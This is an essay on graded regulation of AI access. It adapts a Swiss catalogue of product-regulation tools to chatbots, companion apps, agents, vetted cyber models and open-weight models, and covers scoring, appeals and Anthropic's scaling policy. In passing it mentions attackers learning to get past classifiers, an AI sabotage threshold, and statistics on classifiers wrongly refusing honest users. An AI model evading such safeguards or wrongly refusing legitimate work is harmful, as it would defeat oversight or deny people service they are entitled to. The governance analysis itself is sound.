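One conclusion from the lag is that controls only delay attackers. If an open-weight model will soon be able to do the same, strict access burdens honest users now and attackers get what they want a little later. The other conclusion is that defenders need this delay, because attackers can't use a flaw that was repaired before they could find it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. A major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*.

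The right conclusion depends on how quickly people can repair software. If the lag is 13 weeks, and defenders take one week to find a flaw, four to write and test a repair, and six to get it installed, they finish with two weeks to spare. But a hospital that updates its equipment once a year might stay exposed for most of that year. Help with faster updates would benefit the hospital more than another month of restricted access.

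The head start can also recur, because each stronger closed model can find flaws that the previous one missed. If defenders get the new model first, they have another few months to repair those flaws. Controls that give defenders only a short head start with each model could therefore protect people for years, provided that closed models stay ahead of uncontrolled ones and defenders use the time. This seems to be the strongest reply to the complaint that controls are only temporary.

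It is also a strong argument against the way the government acted in June. Even the approved organisations lost access to Mythos for two weeks, about 15 per cent of a 13-week head start, and foreign partners waited longer. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it to defend or attack networks.

Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months would help defenders less in biology. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop, and distributing them took longer. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, its developer would need to keep the weights private until protection against such a virus was in place, even if that took many years.

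## Combining the tools into a graded menu

Anyone who chooses a setting for each tool still needs to check whether the settings together make a sensible mix. The Swiss commission does this with a score. For each of the 26 tools, it subtracts the preferred setting from the current one, then adds up the differences. A negative total means too little regulation.

Suppose, using invented ratings, that the law on a new alcoholic drink differs from what the commission wants on only four of the 26 tools.

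| Tool | Current | Preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales permit | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Hours of sale | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Advertising | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Level of taxation | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | | | −5 |

The drink is underregulated, mainly because of its advertising.

### Flaws in the total

In the total, a rule that is too strict cancels out one that is too loose. For example, an AI model that can write working attack code might be open to anyone when only vetted users should have it, while the law heavily restricts advertising for it, although the advertising does no harm. If the rule on users is 4 steps too loose and the rule on advertising is 4 steps too strict, the total is 0, the same as for a perfect mix.

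The commission also adds up numbers that only rank the settings. "Tight" is stricter than "substantial", but nobody has shown that this step is as big as the one from no regulation to minimal regulation. If the commission wanted to turn a product's tight advertising rules into a ban (5 − 6 = −1) and relax the limits on its hours of sale from substantial to minimal (4 − 2 = +2), the total would be +1 and the product would count as overregulated. If a ban were scored as 10 because it ends advertising altogether, the total would be −3 and the product would count as underregulated, even though the order of the settings and the commission's wishes would be the same.

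Every tool counts equally, so domains with more tools have more weight in the total. Distribution has 11 of the 26 tools, so it accounts for 42 per cent of the possible points. Four tools (12, 13, 15 and 16) require sellers or makers to inform the buyer, while only one sets the level of taxation. Information can therefore change the total four times as much as tax, although the alcohol review by Babor and colleagues ranks taxes at the top and information programmes near the bottom.

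A ban scores 6 even if nobody obeys it, and the sum can count it more than once. The cannabis profile shows bans on several tools that all follow from one decision to prohibit the drug, so the total probably overstates how far the law is from what the commission wants.

These flaws matter less for the commission's own use of the score, which was to sort 15 products into three groups. Most of the differences for tobacco are in the same direction, so little cancels out, and different weights would probably leave tobacco in the same group. Outsiders cannot check this for most products, however, because the risk profiles are not public. According to SKBS's *Bericht der EKSN «Risiken regulieren»* (2025), the commission offered to work them out with interested people in a workshop. A workshop might teach the method well, but it would not show how the commission arrived at its own ratings.

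### A repair

A regulator can stop the cancelling by keeping two sums, and can give more weight to the tools that matter most for the product:

shortfall = sum of weight × (needed − current), over the tools that are too loose

excess = sum of weight × (current − needed), over the tools that are too strict

If the rule on users has a weight of 3 and the rule on advertising a weight of 1, the model that writes attack code gets a shortfall of 12 and an excess of 4. The regulator can see that the rule on users needs tightening and the rule on advertising needs relaxing.

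The weights are still a matter of judgement and the steps on the scale are unequal, so the regulator should also name a few essential tools for each product and set a minimum for each tool. A product that falls below any of these minimums fails, whatever its two sums are. This test needs only a ranking of settings, which the six-point scale provides, so I would pass or fail products on the minimums alone and use the sums only to find what to look at next.

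Toh and Jain prevent cancelling in a similar way, by giving a system the highest tier any of their scales indicates. But a high tier brings a whole package of restrictions. Minimums for single tools let a regulator require strict testing of a model without also requiring identity checks for all its users.

Toh and Jain also express the limit on access as a formula. They write *X* for the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and *R* for the expected risk. The widest access allowed is then

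*B* = the largest *X* for which *R* ≤ *R*max

where *R*max is the most risk the regulator will tolerate. *R* depends on the system's capability, its autonomy, the field of use and the strength of the remaining controls, which weaken as access widens. Toh and Jain do not show how to measure *R*, so the formula cannot produce a setting. It is also only a ceiling, so it would allow any amount of needless restriction. Toh and Jain do warn against locking down systems that pose little risk, but a regulator would need something like the excess sum to find such cases.

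### Five products, ten tools

The table applies this approach to five products. The settings are the author's illustration of what each product needs, not ratings by the commission or any regulator. Essential tools are in bold, and their settings are also the minimum. The last row, a permit for the buyer, is not in the Swiss catalogue.

| Tool | Chatbot for adults | Companion app open to minors | General agent with classifiers | Vetted cyber model without them | Open-weight model |
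|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Developer's licence and testing | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | **5** |
| 3 Limits on training material | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **5** |
| 5 Seller's permit | 1 | 3 | 3 | **5** | 3† |
| 6 Age limit | 3 | **5** | 3 | 4 | 3† |
| 10 Restrictions on what the model will do | 2 | **5** | **5** | 2 | 4† |
| 14 Help for users at risk | **3** | **5** | 2 | 1 | 2† |
| 18 Advertising | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
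| 24 Time limits on use | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 Limits tied to an activity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer's permit (added) | 1 | 1 | 2 | **5** | 1 |

† Nobody can enforce this setting on a downloaded copy.

The chatbot runs on a model that gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere, so most of its access controls are set low. Help for users at risk is essential, because some people will tell a chatbot about a crisis before they tell anyone else. A light age check is enough to give most teenagers a safer version.

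The companion app uses a similar model but gets the strictest settings on age, functions and help. These three tools work only together. An age check is useless if the app then treats a 13-year-old like an adult, and the app cannot switch off romantic role play for minors without knowing which users they are. The app needs no buyer's permit, because the danger is to the user.

The agent and the cyber model could share the same weights, as Fable and Mythos do. Classifiers provide most of the protection for the agent, so restrictions on what the model will do are set at 5, while the buyer needs little more than a registered account. The cyber model has few restrictions on what it does but strict checks on who uses it. A regulator could accept either arrangement, but not a model rated 2 on both rows.

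An agent's autonomy also affects how strict its settings should be. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs. A system at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. In their scheme, levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier, which only vetted organisations may use. This could close many coding agents to the public. The table instead sets limits tied to an activity at 4. Anyone could then use the agent to write software, but it would need a person's approval before it changed a live system.

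The column totals again give little information. The cyber model and the open-weight model both total 30, although they differ on six of the ten tools. The companion app has the highest total, 36, because more of these tools happen to bear on dependence, not because it could do the most harm.

### The open-weight model after release

A dagger marks four of the open-weight model's settings. A regulator can still apply these settings to companies that host the model, but each falls to 1 on a downloaded copy, so the column total drops from 30 to 22.

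The other settings last longer, though some last only in part. Toh and Jain point out that the results of pre-release testing do not carry over to derivatives. Someone can retrain the published model, merge it with another, compress it or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the new version. Limits on training material last until a user finds the missing material and trains the model on it. Rules on advertising and on particular activities hold up best, because they apply to organisations that a regulator can find. For example, a hospital has to follow the rules on ranking emergency patients whether it rents or downloads the model.

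The buyer's permit is at 1 because a check at the point of download is weak. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls such a check unreliable because an approved user can send the weights to someone else, though it still creates a barrier. Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, began in 2022 with hosted access and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

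A developer should therefore publish a model's weights only if the model would be acceptable with every dagger setting at 1. If a model is safe only while its classifiers run, the developer should not publish its weights, however good the classifiers are.

### What should move a setting

Toh and Jain would give a system the widest access its tier allows if test results show that it meets the tier's safety requirements. Until its developer supplies that evidence, the system would get the narrowest access or move up a tier. For an open-weight model, they think the test that matters is whether the safeguards survive retraining by an attacker.

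A regulator should judge frequent, limited harms by their rate per request. Ten incidents in a billion requests are a much better record than five in a million. For a harm as severe as an attack on a hospital network, one incident justifies a stricter access setting immediately. That setting should lapse after, say, 30 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it, because emergency rules otherwise tend to stay in place. Providers that monitor carefully will find more incidents, so the regulator should punish providers more heavily for concealing incidents than for reporting many.

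If an uncontrolled model matches a controlled one on a particular ability, the controls on that ability may no longer be justified. But every developer can use this argument, so they could all cite one another to loosen their controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, partly addresses this. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the company's risk reports. When a decision to go ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. A regulator could similarly require more senior approval whenever rival models are the reason for loosening a setting.

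*Wrongly refused requests.* Suppose verified security professionals send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifiers block 400, including all the malicious ones.

share of blocks that were wrong = 300 / 400 = 75 per cent

share of honest requests refused = 300 / 9,900 ≈ 3 per cent

A provider could cite the second figure to defend its classifiers, and a critic could cite the first to attack them. The second better measures how often honest users run into trouble, and providers should publish it separately for each profession or field. If it is high, the best response is usually to make vetted access easier to get, because loosening the classifiers would also help attackers.

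*The cost of running a model.* *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it. In early 2025, running the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at full precision and maximum length took 12 high-end chips, which cost about $300,000. DeepSeek's v3 needed about $256,000 worth. Smaller models that DeepSeek derived from its reasoning model could run on a single chip, and some on a personal computer. A fall in hardware prices or a good compressed version can therefore let many more people run a published model, and a regulator should treat either as a reason for review.

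Reviews also need a timetable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it has released new versions of its top models at shorter intervals, so a version can be released and replaced between two reports. Its policy therefore requires a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A regulator would likewise need both regular reviews and extra ones triggered by such releases.

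### Who decides, and how a user appeals

Toh and Jain describe three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. A regulator can set thresholds in law, which have authority but change slowly and fit individual models badly. An independent body can certify each assignment against published tests. Toh and Jain prefer the independent body within a country. Across borders, they prefer a standards organisation modelled on the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols. But that organisation cannot force anyone to adopt its standards, so a regulator would still have to enforce the tiers.

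A menu of separate tools makes it possible to divide the work:

| Decision | Who should make it | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of classifiers, usage quotas | The company, above the regulator's minimum | A reviewer at the company, then an independent body |
| Approval of a vetted user | An independent body, or the company until one exists | A second reviewer, then a court |
| Minimum settings, age limits, permits for sellers | The regulator, under a statute | A court |
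| Suspension of a model | The regulator, with written reasons and an end date | A court, under an urgent procedure |

The company should control what has to change within hours, such as a classifier that attackers have just learned to get past, but not the minimums, because it earns money when they are low. A court can check whether the regulator had the power to act, followed its own procedure and kept the restriction proportionate, but it is badly placed to decide whether a setting should be 3 or 4.

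An appeal by a user could work like this:

1. The provider tells the user which subject led to the refusal and whether vetted access would lift it. It does not have to reveal which words set off the classifier, since attackers would use that information.
2. A user with repeated refusals, a rejected application or a suspended account can ask for a review. An employee who had no part in the first decision answers within five working days.
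3. If the company upholds its decision, the user can go to the independent body, which can overrule it and publishes how often each provider loses.
4. Either side can ask a court to check whether the decision was lawful.

A large provider may refuse millions of requests, so people cannot review every refusal. For single refusals, published error rates have to replace individual appeals. Someone repairing a hospital's network during an attack cannot wait five days, so the provider should be able to grant narrow access for a day while it considers the case.

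Existing company rules do little for users who want to appeal. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. None of the policy's eight governance measures lets customers appeal.

### Other graded schemes

The idea of graded access to AI predates the Swiss report. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers let people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of handing it over. The developer would have to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. The first task is close to tool 10. The second has no exact equivalent in the catalogue, though hard-to-crush OxyContin tablets served the same purpose. A 2023 paper on extreme risks, by Shevlane and others, dealt with testing for dangerous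 capabilities. Structured access needs such tests because a developer has to know what a system can do before deciding what to restrict. Toh and Jain want these tests to count most in separating their middle tier from their top one.

Solaiman's gradient has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API or cloud service, downloadable, and fully open. OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months while it studied the possible harms. The gradient is easy to understand and shows clearly where a developer loses control. But it covers only one control, how the model is released. A companion app for teenagers and a tool that sorts invoices may both use hosted access, although they need quite different rules.

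In a 2025 paper, Solaiman and colleagues address part of this problem by breaking access down into the resources a user needs, how easy the system is to use, and how useful it is for the user's purpose. A simple interface can make even a closed model accessible to malicious people with few computer skills. The Swiss commission makes a similar distinction. It defines regulation as influencing a product's availability, accessibility and attractiveness, and its catalogue lists tools for each.

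The leading developers' own frameworks grade by capability. Toh and Jain write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds at which stronger security and stricter deployment limits apply. They object that such frameworks include little about who may obtain a capability, but this is only partly true of Anthropic's current policy. Once a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, the policy calls for classifiers and for access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers.

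Anthropic's other three thresholds concern help with novel weapons of these kinds, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. Hacking has no threshold of its own, although it is the main reason the company restricts Mythos. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, so a companion app that made thousands of teenagers dependent would not cross any threshold. Anthropic covers other harms in its usage policy.

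The thresholds have also become less binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

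The Swiss list covers more people and more kinds of harm than these schemes do. Neither Solaiman's six levels nor Anthropic's thresholds include a setting for advertising, a seller's permit or a levy that pays for prevention. Each Swiss tool also has its own setting, so a regulator can loosen one rule without moving the product to another tier.

The list is weaker on what happens before and after a sale. It has no tool for guarding the product against theft, although stolen model weights would make most of the other tools ineffective. It also has no tool for monitoring a product in use, repairing it or withdrawing it from a customer, because a shop cannot do any of that with a bottle it has sold. A bottle also does nothing by itself, so the commission had no reason to list limits on how independently a product can act. For AI agents, a regulator would have to add a tool that sets how long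 they may work without supervision, how much money they may spend and which actions need a person's approval.
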